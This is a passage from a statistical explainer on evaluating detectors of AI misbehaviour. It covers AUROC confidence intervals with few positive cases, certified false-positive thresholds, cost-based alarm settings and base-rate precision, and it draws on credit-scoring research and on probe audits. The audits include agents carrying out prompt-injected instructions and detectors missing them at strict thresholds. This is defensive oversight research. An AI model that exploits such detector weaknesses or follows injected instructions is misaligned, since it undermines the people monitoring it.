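- Their sum is 9.32. Dividing by 8,000 gives a variance of 0.00117 and a standard error of 0.034.

The last of the three terms makes up 99% of the total. After division by m × n it is almost exactly (Q₂ − A²)/m, which depends on the number of positives but hardly at all on the number of negatives. It reflects how much misbehaving trajectories differ from each other in how easy they are to detect. Extra honest trajectories show more precisely where each of the 20 ranks, but they can't show what a twenty-first would look like. The same formula gives the following standard errors for other test sets, with the AUROC still at 0.95:

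| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.015 |

A developer could therefore discard nine in ten of the honest trajectories and lose almost nothing in the precision of the AUROC, whereas 20 more misbehaving ones would cut the standard error by nearly a third. (Negatives matter far more for setting an alarm threshold, which depends on the few highest honest scores.)

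The planning formula relies on a guess about the shape of the scores, so its result can be well off. In one portfolio that Engelmann and colleagues drew from Bundesbank data, with 20 defaulters and 480 other firms, a model had an AUROC of 0.859 and an estimated standard error of 0.038, whereas the planning formula would have given 0.053. Once the scores exist, a developer should use the standard error estimated from them.

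For the invented detector, the standard error depends on how the eight misbehaving trajectories below the threshold score. Together they outscore honest trajectories in 2,800 comparisons. If each of the eight outscores the same 350 honest trajectories, the standard error is 0.015. If seven of them score just below the highest honest trajectory and the eighth outscores only seven honest ones, the standard error is 0.049. In both cases the AUROC is 0.95 and the detector catches 12 of 20. The one very low score in the second case suggests that there may be more misbehaving trajectories like it, and a sample of 20 gives little information about how many. A reader given only the AUROC and the size of the test set cannot tell the two cases apart.

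### Why normal intervals fail near 1

With the planning value of 0.034 for the standard error, the 95% interval for the invented detector's AUROC runs from 0.883 to 1.017, and the interval for its AR from 0.77 to 1.03. Neither measure can exceed 1, and cutting the intervals off there doesn't correct the lower limits, which are unreliable too. An AUROC estimate of 0.95 can be at most 0.05 too low but much further too high, so the interval should reach further down than up. The standard error also tends to shrink as the estimate rises, so a test set that happens to contain no hard cases produces both an inflated AUROC and a narrow interval around it.

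*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) measured the effect by simulating medical tests, with 10,000 runs for each setting. With a true AUROC of 0.9 and 20 cases in each class, two versions of the untransformed interval contained the true value only 88% and 89% of the time. The reference method, which calculates the interval on the logit scale, contained it about 95% of the time and never extended outside the range from 0 to 1.

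The logit of A is log(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit. It stretches the scale near 1, so that going from 0.95 to 0.99 is a bigger step than going from 0.85 to 0.90. For the invented detector the calculation is:

1. The logit of 0.95 is log(19) = 2.944.
2. The standard error on the logit scale is the original one divided by A(1 − A), which is 0.0341/0.0475 = 0.719.
3. The interval on that scale is 2.944 ± 1.96 × 0.719, or 1.536 to 4.353.
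4. Converting both limits back with 1/(1 + e^−x) gives 0.823 to 0.987.

The AR interval follows by doubling each limit and subtracting 1, which gives 0.65 to 0.97. Here are both kinds of interval for the three standard errors above:

| Invented case | Standard error | Normal interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight misses all outscore the same 350 honest trajectories | 0.015 | 0.920 to 0.980 | 0.910 to 0.973 |
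| Planning formula | 0.034 | 0.883 to 1.017 | 0.823 to 0.987 |
| One of the eight outscores only seven honest trajectories | 0.049 | 0.854 to 1.046 | 0.715 to 0.993 |

Other work supports the logit scale. *ssROC* (2023), which studies algorithms that identify patients with a given condition, recommends logit-based intervals for the TPR and similar rates because they had the best coverage overall. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, found coverage close to 95% in fairly balanced samples with as few as 63 cases in total. Kottas and colleagues found that coverage fell slightly below 95% with nine negatives for each positive, and the invented test set has 20 for each positive. A 95% logit interval for a detector tested on such a set is therefore best read as approximate, and probably a little too narrow.

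Kottas and colleagues also propose a simpler formula for readers who know only the AUROC and the total number of cases, as may happen when checking a published detector. The formula assumes classes of equal size, and its coverage fell to between 76% and 78% when there were nine negatives per positive. For the invented detector it gives an interval of 0.93 to 0.97, which is too narrow because the formula in effect counts many of the 400 honest trajectories as misbehaving ones.

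Shu and Zou use the logit interval to calculate how many cases a test needs. The developer chooses a target for the interval's lower limit and the probability of reaching it. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.95, the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, and the test set has 20 honest trajectories for each misbehaving one. The developer then needs 24 misbehaving trajectories for an 80% chance that the lower limit exceeds 0.85, and 62 for the same chance that it exceeds 0.90.

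### When the test set shows perfect separation

Detectors sometimes reach an AUROC of exactly 1 on a small test set, and none of the methods above then gives a usable confidence interval. The normal interval has zero width because the estimated variance is zero. The logit interval cannot be computed because the logit of 1 is infinite. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every resample of the observed cases gives an AUROC of 1.

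*A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* considers a medical test that perfectly separates 26 patients from 41 controls. It replaces the highest control value with the lowest patient value, which creates one tie and allows the logit interval to be computed. This adjustment is conservative, but it lowers the estimated AUC only very slightly. With 20 positives and 400 negatives, the lower limit would be about 0.999, which is higher than 20 positives can support.

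A detector can perfectly separate a small sample of positives from honest work and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that the sample happens not to contain. Suppose the detector can't distinguish a tenth of all misbehaviour from honest work but separates the rest perfectly. Its true AUROC is 0.95, because that tenth scores above honest work only half the time. The chance that 20 random positives include none of that tenth is 0.9^20, or 12%, so a perfect result would not be surprising. For that chance to fall to 5%, the hidden share would have to be about 14%, which gives an AUROC of 0.93. A developer who sees perfect separation on 20 positives could reasonably report 0.93 as a lower limit, assuming that any undetected misbehaviour looks like honest work instead of scoring even lower.

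### How few positives are too few

Engelmann and colleagues advised having at least 50 defaults before relying on the normal interval, but they also compared it with the bootstrap on smaller samples. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement, and recalculates the AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives an interval. For the model with 20 defaulters mentioned above, the normal interval was 0.786 to 0.933 and the bootstrap interval was 0.780 to 0.923. The two were fairly close even with ten defaulters, and Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the normal interval was usable for practically all the rating systems they had seen.

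Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so that comparison doesn't show that either is accurate. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, Tasche (2009) simulated scores from distributions with a known AUROC of 71.6%. Each simulated sample had 250 surviving borrowers and between 5 and 50 defaulters. For each number of defaulters, Tasche ran the experiment 100 times, with 999 bootstrap resamples each time, and counted how often three kinds of 95% interval contained the true value. One of the three, the kernel interval, comes from a bootstrap that calculates the AUROC from smoothed score distributions.

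| Defaulters | Normal | Bootstrap | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 82 | 81 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| 15 | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With 100 repetitions, these counts have a margin of error of several points, so the small differences with 20 or more defaulters could be due to chance. With fewer than 20, coverage is poor, and the normal interval does at least as well as the other two.

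Tasche also checked how often each interval included 50%, the value for a useless score, using an exact Mann–Whitney test as the benchmark. With five defaulters, the test failed to rule out a useless score in 57 of 100 samples, while the normal interval included 50% in 47 and the bootstrap interval in 38. With 20 defaulters, the test and the normal interval each failed to rule out a useless score in 10 of 100 samples, and the bootstrap interval in 7. Tasche concludes that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for samples with up to about 20 defaulters.

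Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when positives are few, partly because a few cases can form only a limited number of distinct samples. For n different cases, that number is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n − 1, which is 126 for five cases, 1,716 for seven and 92,378 for ten. When Tasche drew 1,000 resamples from five cases, an average of only 117 were different, or 52 when two of the five cases had the same score. Tasche found it slightly astonishing that the intervals were still too narrow with 15 defaulters, which can form plenty of distinct samples. Resampling also narrows the intervals slightly because it multiplies the standard error of an average by √((n − 1)/n), an understatement of 3% for 15 cases. More fundamentally, the bootstrap can only reuse the positives that the developer already has.

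In Tasche's simulation, 20 positives appeared to be enough, compared with 50 under the earlier rule of thumb. That conclusion is too optimistic for AI detectors, because the simulation used a true AUROC of 0.716, far from the upper limit of 1. Untransformed intervals performed badly in the simulations by Kottas and colleagues with 20 positives and an AUROC of 0.9. Fifty positives remain a sensible target for a detector with an AUROC above 0.9, and the logit interval is the safer choice when there are fewer.

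Tasche ran a second simulation with only 17 possible ratings in place of continuous scores, similar to the output of a transcript monitor that returns round numbers. Coverage was more erratic and dipped to between 87% and 90% even with 40 defaulters. In one sample of five defaulters, all five had bad ratings by chance, so the measured AUROC was 95.2%, with a bootstrap interval from 91.4% to 100%, although the true value was 71.4%. A probe tested on five positives could look excellent for the same reason, and the error would carry over into any probabilities derived from its scores.

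### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

When two detectors have scored the same cases, checking whether their AUROC intervals overlap is a poor way to tell if one is better. A trajectory that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other, so a difficult test set lowers both AUROCs and leaves the difference between them largely unchanged.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, developed a test that takes this into account, and Engelmann and colleagues adapted it for rating systems. It requires the covariance σ̂₁₂ between the two AUROCs. The derivation is the same as for the variance, except that each product combines a comparison made by one system with a comparison made by the other. The test statistic is

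T = (Â₁ − Â₂)² / (σ̂₁² + σ̂₂² − 2σ̂₁₂)

If the two true AUROCs are equal, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A positive covariance makes the denominator smaller and the test more sensitive.

Accounting for the covariance between two AUROC estimates can make a large difference. Engelmann and colleagues compared two models that differed in only one accounting ratio, on about 200,000 balance sheets with roughly 825 defaults. The AUROCs were 0.8119 and 0.8081, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. But the correlation between the estimates was 0.98, and the test of their difference gave a p-value of 0.0007. Without the covariance, the difference of 0.0038 would have had a standard error of about 0.009 and would not have been statistically significant. Comparing models on the same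 cases can't fully make up for a shortage of defaults. When they repeated the comparison on 500 firms with 100 defaults, the correlation was just as high but the p-value was 0.86.

For the invented detector, suppose a rival has an AUROC of 0.90 on the same 420 trajectories. The planning formula gives the rival a standard error of 0.046. The significance of the difference of 0.05 depends on the correlation between the two estimates:

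| Correlation (invented) | Standard error of the difference | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 5.3 |

The same results could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence that the first detector is better, depending on the correlation. Developers can calculate the correlation only if they keep each detector's score for every case, and can rarely do so from published summaries. Testing both detectors on the same cases also reduces the number of cases to label. Shu and Zou plan a comparison of two ways to analyse heart scans, with assumed AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.80. To show a difference of more than 0.05 with 80% assurance, they need 127 patients if the correlation is 0.8, and 434 if they ignore the correlation. A developer who tests for a fall in AUROC over time usually has different trajectories in each period, so loses this advantage.

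### Cases that are not independent

The formulas assume that cases are independent. Test sets for AI agents often break this assumption, because developers run the same task several times or create variants of one scenario. McNeil and Hanley (1984) listed correlation between cases as a complication of ROC analysis in medicine.

Suppose the 20 misbehaving trajectories come from five tasks with four runs each. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 trajectories provide as much information as eight independent ones, and the planning formula's standard error rises from 0.034 to 0.054. If all four runs of a task always behave alike, the effective number of positives is five, and the standard error is 0.068.

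A bootstrap can allow for this if it resamples whole tasks. Each repetition draws tasks with replacement, takes every trajectory from each drawn task, and recalculates the AUROC. Resampling single trajectories would treat four near-copies as four separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. To compare two detectors, the developer uses the same drawn tasks for both, which preserves the pairing. But five tasks still allow only 126 distinct samples, so the interval has the weaknesses that Tasche found with five defaulters. The developer can remedy this by collecting misbehaviour from more tasks, since more runs of the same five add little.

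Matched designs such as *DecepEval*, where each task has a neutral and a deceptive version, also require resampling both versions together. Here the correct interval may be narrower, because if a topic raises the scores of both versions equally, the shift cancels out when the two are compared.

### Training on a handful of positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained activation probes on one to ten positive examples and many negatives. One task was to recognise spam emails, with 1,750 negatives, and the other was to detect dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark, with 340 negatives. They compared these probes with others trained on equally small numbers of both classes.

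The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam examples. Doubling the positives this way worked about as well as doubling them with real examples, but much larger amounts of synthetic data made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the style of the generated text. On text-message spam, a type of data the probes had not seen in training, the benefit of extra negatives was unclear, since the AUROC rose by 0.012 but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 0.031.

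These findings are about training, but Tyagi and Heimersheim still needed labelled test cases to measure them. They evaluated every probe on a held-out set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The paper doesn't give the number of positives in either test set, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for any one probe. Averaging over splits shows whether a training method tends to help, but a team with three known cases of misbehaviour can't learn from that average how good its own probe is.

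Negatives can help in training because the probe learns from them what normal activations look like, which makes the few positives easier to distinguish. In validation, the uncertainty comes mainly from the variety among positives, and negatives contain no information about that variety. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not set aside positives for choosing the probes' settings, reasoning that a team with only a handful could not spare them. Such a team would have even fewer to spare for a test.

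Their result is still useful because a team that needs fewer positives for training can keep more for testing. Suppose the developers of the invented detector had only 20 misbehaving trajectories for both purposes. If they trained on ten and tested on the other ten, the planning formula would give a standard error of 0.048. If they needed only three for training, testing on the remaining 17 would lower it to 0.037. They could add synthetic positives to the training set but should keep them out of the test set. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of their generated emails were very similar to each other, and near-copies in a test set narrow the interval without adding evidence.

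## Setting an alarm threshold that the data can support

A detector raises alarms at one threshold, but its AUROC summarises its performance across all possible thresholds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) note in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* that the AUROC is the average TPR when every FPR from 0% to 100% counts equally. FPRs above 5% therefore get 95% of the weight in the average, even though the invented detector would raise 4,995 false alarms a month at an FPR of 5%, more than most teams could review.

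### What the AUROC leaves out

Two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds that matter. *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring* (Kochański, 2024) compares two hypothetical scorecards, both with an AUROC of 0.85, on loan applicants of whom 8% would default. If a bank rejects the 10% of applicants with the worst scores, the default rate among accepted applicants falls to 4.02% with the first scorecard and 5.15% with the second, so the first catches about 55% of the defaulters and the second about 42%. The second scorecard is better at finding the safest customers, but that does not help when the goal is to detect unsafe behaviour.

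Kochański draws these curves with a formula that assumes normally distributed scores in both classes:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) × √(1 + b²) + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and b is the standard deviation of the negative scores divided by that of the positive scores. The two scorecards have b = 0.77 and b = 1.3. The same formula with an AUROC of 0.95 gives these TPRs:

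| b | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 79% | 61% | 38% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 1.3 | 71% | 37% | 9% |

The lower the FPR a team can afford, the less the AUROC reveals about how much misbehaviour the detector will catch.

Whether an AUROC is high enough also depends on what the detector is for. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) starts from a lender's business target and calculates the lowest accuracy ratio that could meet it. The example scorecard's accuracy ratio of 0.602 was enough for a profit target (which required 0.536), but not for a target that combined an approval rate with a limit on defaults (which required 0.666). A detector developer can do the same calculation. If the scores for misbehaviour and for other behaviour are normally distributed with equal spread, catching 60% of misbehaviour requires an AUROC of 0.966 at an FPR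 of 1%, and 0.991 at an FPR of 0.1%.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos also object to the cost assumptions implicit in the AUROC. Each threshold minimises expected cost only at a certain ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss, so averaging over thresholds also means averaging over cost ratios. The weight on each ratio depends on the detector's own scores, so the AUROC evaluates two detectors under different costs, even though the task determines the costs. Their alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector.

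Kochański answers that no single number suits a score with several uses. The two scorecards have H measures of 0.325 and 0.193, which misleadingly suggests that the second is simply worse. This objection matters less for a detector used only to raise alarms.

### Measuring performance at low false positive rates

The most direct alternative is to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, do this for a probe that looks for criminal hacking. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of agent transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. (Detection is counted per chunk and false alarms per transcript, so the two rates don't describe the same unit.)

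A TPR at one FPR can be unstable, because a few high-scoring negatives determine the threshold. The partial AUROC is steadier. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen limit β, and dividing it by β gives the average TPR over that range. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a common way to rescale it:

standardised partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

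A useless detector has an area of β²/2 and a perfect one has an area of β, so the result is again 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The previous section described two ways in which the invented detector could reach an AUROC of 0.95. Both measures distinguish them:

| Invented case | AUROC | TPR at FPR 5% | Standardised partial AUROC, FPR 0–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight misses all outscore the same 350 honest trajectories | 0.95 | 60% | 0.79 |
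| Seven misses score just below the highest honest trajectory, and the eighth outscores only seven | 0.95 | 95% | 0.97 |

The choice of measure can change a conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of two ROC curves from one reader of CT scans. The curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0% to 10%. Developers should therefore choose the measure and the FPR before they see results. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) recommends training for the partial AUROC and then setting the threshold as a separate step.

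### Certifying a threshold from honest scores

If the threshold is set as low as possible while no more than 5% of honest test cases raise an alarm, the true FPR will often be above 5%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, and the true FPR was above 5% in about half of them. This happens because a sample is roughly as likely to contain too few high-scoring honest cases as too many.

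Their remedy is to leave a margin that depends on the number of negatives. Gao applies the same method to activation probes:

1. Collect m independent honest units that played no part in training the detector, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, and call the r-th highest T_r. Raise an alarm only for scores strictly above T_r.
3. The true FPR is the share of the whole honest population that scores above T_r. It exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the m sampled units came from the top-scoring α of that population.
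4. Each sampled unit has a probability α of coming from there. The probability of fewer than r such units is the sum of C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j) for j from 0 to r − 1, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m.
5. Equivalently, the true FPR follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution if the scores are continuous. Its 95th percentile is an upper bound on the FPR with 95% confidence.
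6. Use the largest r whose bound is within the limit, because a larger r means a lower threshold and more detections. If even r = 1 fails, the data can't support any threshold at that limit.

The last step implies a minimum number of negatives. With r = 1, the sum in step 4 has a single term, (1 − α)^m. This has to be no larger than δ, the accepted risk of breaking the limit, so m must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

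| FPR limit | Independent honest units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(Tong and colleagues print 45 for a limit of 10% at 95% confidence and 29 for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. Their formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

The method works for any score distribution, including one with ties. Suppose a transcript monitor returns round numbers and 20 honest trajectories share the score T_r. None of them raises an alarm under the strict rule, so the bound still holds, though it is looser than necessary. But the honest units must be independent of each other and come from the same population as the honest units in deployment.

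### What the invented test set supports

The invented detector's threshold is the highest of 400 honest scores, so m is 400 and r is 1. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.75%. The developers measured an FPR of zero, but they can only claim with 95% confidence that the true FPR is below about 0.75%, which would allow up to 745 false alarms a month. They cannot certify an FPR of 0.1%, because that would take 2,995 honest trajectories.

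If the 400 trajectories were four runs each of 100 tasks, the bound would be even weaker. The safe approach is to count each task once, using its highest score, which leaves 100 independent units and a bound of 3.0%.

The developers could also accept a higher limit, such as 5%, for which the method allows the 13th-highest honest score as the threshold. Twelve of the 400 honest trajectories then raise an alarm, so the measured FPR is 3%, which leaves a margin of two percentage points for chance. This catches more misbehaviour only if some of the eight missed trajectories score above the new threshold. The TPR rises from 60% to 95% if seven of them score just below the highest honest trajectory, but it stays at 60% if all eight score above the same 350 honest trajectories and below the other 50.

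The TPR is also uncertain. At the original threshold, the detector caught 12 of 20 misbehaving trajectories, which gives an exact 95% interval for the TPR of about 36% to 81%. If the true TPR were 36%, the detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and if it were 81%, a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or fewer. Of the 100 misbehaving trajectories assumed each month, the detector might therefore catch anywhere from 36 to 81 on average. Narrowing this interval would take more misbehaving trajectories, since adding honest ones has no effect on it. If the detector caught 60 of 100 misbehaving trajectories, the interval would run from 50% to 70%.

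If the developers always set the threshold at the highest honest score, collecting more honest trajectories can lower the TPR, because a larger sample usually has a higher maximum. They would then certify a lower FPR, but the detector would miss more deceptive trajectories.

### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao's audit shows what happens when probes with good AUROCs have to meet certified limits. It covers four prediction tasks:

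- **High-stakes inputs.** The detector judges whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation. The unit is one input.
- **Refusals.** The detector predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything. The unit is one request.
- **Prompt injection.** An agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result in which an attacker has planted instructions, taken from the AgentDojo benchmark. The detector predicts whether the agent will carry them out. The unit is one security case, which the agent attempts ten times.
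- **Browser agent.** The detector predicts, before each action, whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software. The unit is a task template from ST-WebAgentBench.

For each task, Gao compared a detector that used only text features, a probe, and a combination of the two. Gao used separate data for training, setting thresholds and testing. Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence for FPR limits of 5% and 10%, fixed them, and then measured the FPR and TPR on the test data. The four tasks had 69, 372, 100 and 23 independent negatives for setting thresholds, respectively.

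| Task | Detector | AUROC | FPR / TPR at 5% limit | FPR / TPR at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| Refusals | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
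| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Prompt injection | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Prompt injection | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Prompt injection | Combined | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Prompt injection | Probe, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| Browser agent | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
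| Browser agent | Probe | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Browser agent | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both limits, and no detector achieved it. The prompt-injection probe that averaged activations over the whole request had the best AUROC for that task, 0.92, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. Part of this gap may arise because Gao calculated that AUROC over single attempts and the TPR over whole cases.

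### Why the alarms fell short

The browser-agent detectors had too little calibration data. With 23 negatives, the lowest FPR that can be certified at 95% confidence is 12.2%, so no threshold met either limit and the detectors had to abstain. They raised no false alarms only because they raised no alarms. More negatives would fix this, but the detectors might still catch very little at the resulting threshold.

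For refusals, the main obstacle at the 5% limit was that the scores of positive and negative cases overlapped. Gao had plenty of negatives (372). Even when Gao dropped the safety margin and matched 5% on the calibration data, the probe's TPR rose only from 71.9% to 74.75%. More calibration data can't help much, so the developer needs a better detector.

The detectors of high-stakes inputs had a mix of both problems. With 69 negatives in the calibration set, the highest negative score was the only threshold that could certify an FPR of at most 5%. That threshold produced an FPR of 1% or less on the test data. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

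In the prompt-injection task, the calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the scores evidently didn't carry over from one set to the other. Gao set the probe's 10% threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 negative scores, which certified an FPR of at most 8.9%. On the test data, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) raised a false alarm. If both sets had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

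A detector can also meet an overall limit but exceed it within one group. At the 5% limit, both of the text detector's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its FPR was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. A developer who needs the limit to hold for every group has to certify each group separately, which takes at least 59 negatives per group for a 5% limit.

### Where probes helped, and how far the audit reaches

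Probes improved detection at low FPRs in two of the four tasks. At the 5% limit, adding the probe to the text detector raised the TPR by 26.5 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7) and by 10.6 points for refusals (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% limit, the gains were 7.6 and 4.1 points, and the interval for high-stakes inputs included zero. The gain for refusals at the 5% limit was still 8.3 points when Gao excluded requests that also appeared in the training data. However, the text detector for high-stakes inputs used only simple word features, and the probe might have added less to a stronger one.

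For refusals, Gao also retrained the probe to maximise the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by full AUROC would therefore have rejected the probe that performed better at the 10% limit. This result is only suggestive, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for the 5% limit cut the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

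None of the audit's four tasks is deception. The models whose behaviour it predicted, where Gao names them, are small open ones with three to seven billion parameters, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The prompt-injection test covered one type of attack and had 38 positive cases, two short of Gao's minimum. Its results also depend on counting ten attempts as one unit. When Gao used one attempt per case and reset the thresholds, the share of positive cases that the text detector caught at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%, though only 14 positive cases remained.

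Gao's audit shows that a good AUROC is no substitute for a test at the intended threshold. It doesn't show that probes generally fail as alarms, and Gao doesn't claim that it does. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on a much bigger model, using over a million labelled chunks, and found that it had a large advantage.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

An FPR limit is a way to control the workload, but it leaves open what the limit should be. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive the answer from the costs of the two kinds of error. With π for the base rate, the expected cost per unit is

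π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

A lower threshold reduces the first term and increases the second. It is worth using if the increase in TPR, divided by the increase in FPR, is greater than

(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)

For a single unit with a known probability p of misbehaviour, the rule is to raise an alarm when p × loss from a miss exceeds (1 − p) × loss from a false alarm. In Tran and Nguyen's version for banks, a lender accepts an applicant if the odds of repayment exceed the loss on a bad loan divided by the revenue from a good one. Most detectors don't produce reliable probabilities, so their developers have to compare thresholds instead.

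Suppose the invented detector's developers are choosing between the highest and the 13th-highest honest score as the alarm threshold. On average, a share r/(m + 1) of honest trajectories scores above the r-th highest of m, so the developers should expect 249 false alarms a month at the higher threshold and 3,239 at the lower one. If seven of the eight misses score just below the highest honest trajectory, the lower threshold catches 35 more misbehaving trajectories a month. The 2,990 extra false alarms come to about 85 for each extra detection, so the lower threshold is worth using if a miss is worse than 85 wasted reviews.

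If the eight misses all outscore the same 350 honest trajectories, the developers would have to lower the threshold to the 51st-highest honest score to catch them. They would then catch 40 more misbehaving trajectories a month, with about 311 extra false alarms for each one. In either case, they don't need an exact price for a miss and only have to judge whether it is above or below the break-even point. This helps because the harm from undetected misbehaviour is much harder to price than a reviewer's time.

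Developers already use weights of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Google DeepMind's misuse probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic thus has ten times the weight of the miss rate, but a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm because ordinary requests are far more common than attacks. At an invented base rate of 0.1%, one miss would count as much as about 100 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

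Cheaper review also justifies a lower threshold. Kramár and colleagues used the probe to classify clear cases and sent only cases with intermediate scores to a language model. This combination had a lower error than the language model alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much to run.

A developer who is mainly concerned about misses can limit them directly. Tasche frames the bank's problem this way, capping the share of defaulters that the bank misses and then flagging as few good borrowers as possible. The certificate can also bound the miss rate, but the bound then depends on the number of misbehaving trajectories. With 20 of them, setting the alarm threshold at their lowest score certifies a miss rate of at most 14%. In the case where one misbehaving trajectory outscores only seven of the 400 honest ones, this threshold would flag the other 393.

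Developers should set the costs and the rank r before they look at the scores of the misbehaving trajectories. If they try many thresholds on the same 20 trajectories and keep the one with the lowest cost, they will tend to overstate its TPR, and the exact interval will no longer apply. They would then need new misbehaving trajectories to measure the TPR at that threshold.

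## Turning scores into probabilities at the real base rate

When the invented detector raises an alarm, a reviewer wants to know how likely it is that the trajectory really contains misbehaviour. The TPR and FPR can't answer this alone, because the answer also depends on how common misbehaviour is. Of all units, a share π × TPR misbehave and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are honest and raise one. Bayes' formula divides the first share by the sum of the two:

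precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The invented detector has a TPR of 60%, an assumed base rate of 0.1% and a certified FPR limit of about 0.75%. At that limit, it would raise 60 true alarms and about 750 false ones a month, so its precision would be about 7%. Its developers should expect 249 false alarms a month on average, which would give a precision of 19%. Uncertainty in the TPR matters less. With the FPR still at 0.75%, raising the TPR from 36% to 81%, the two ends of its interval, increases the precision only from about 5% to 10%.

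The base rate has a much larger effect:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 trajectories | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (as in the test set) | 2,857 | 714 | 80% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 735 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 749 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 750 | 0.8% |

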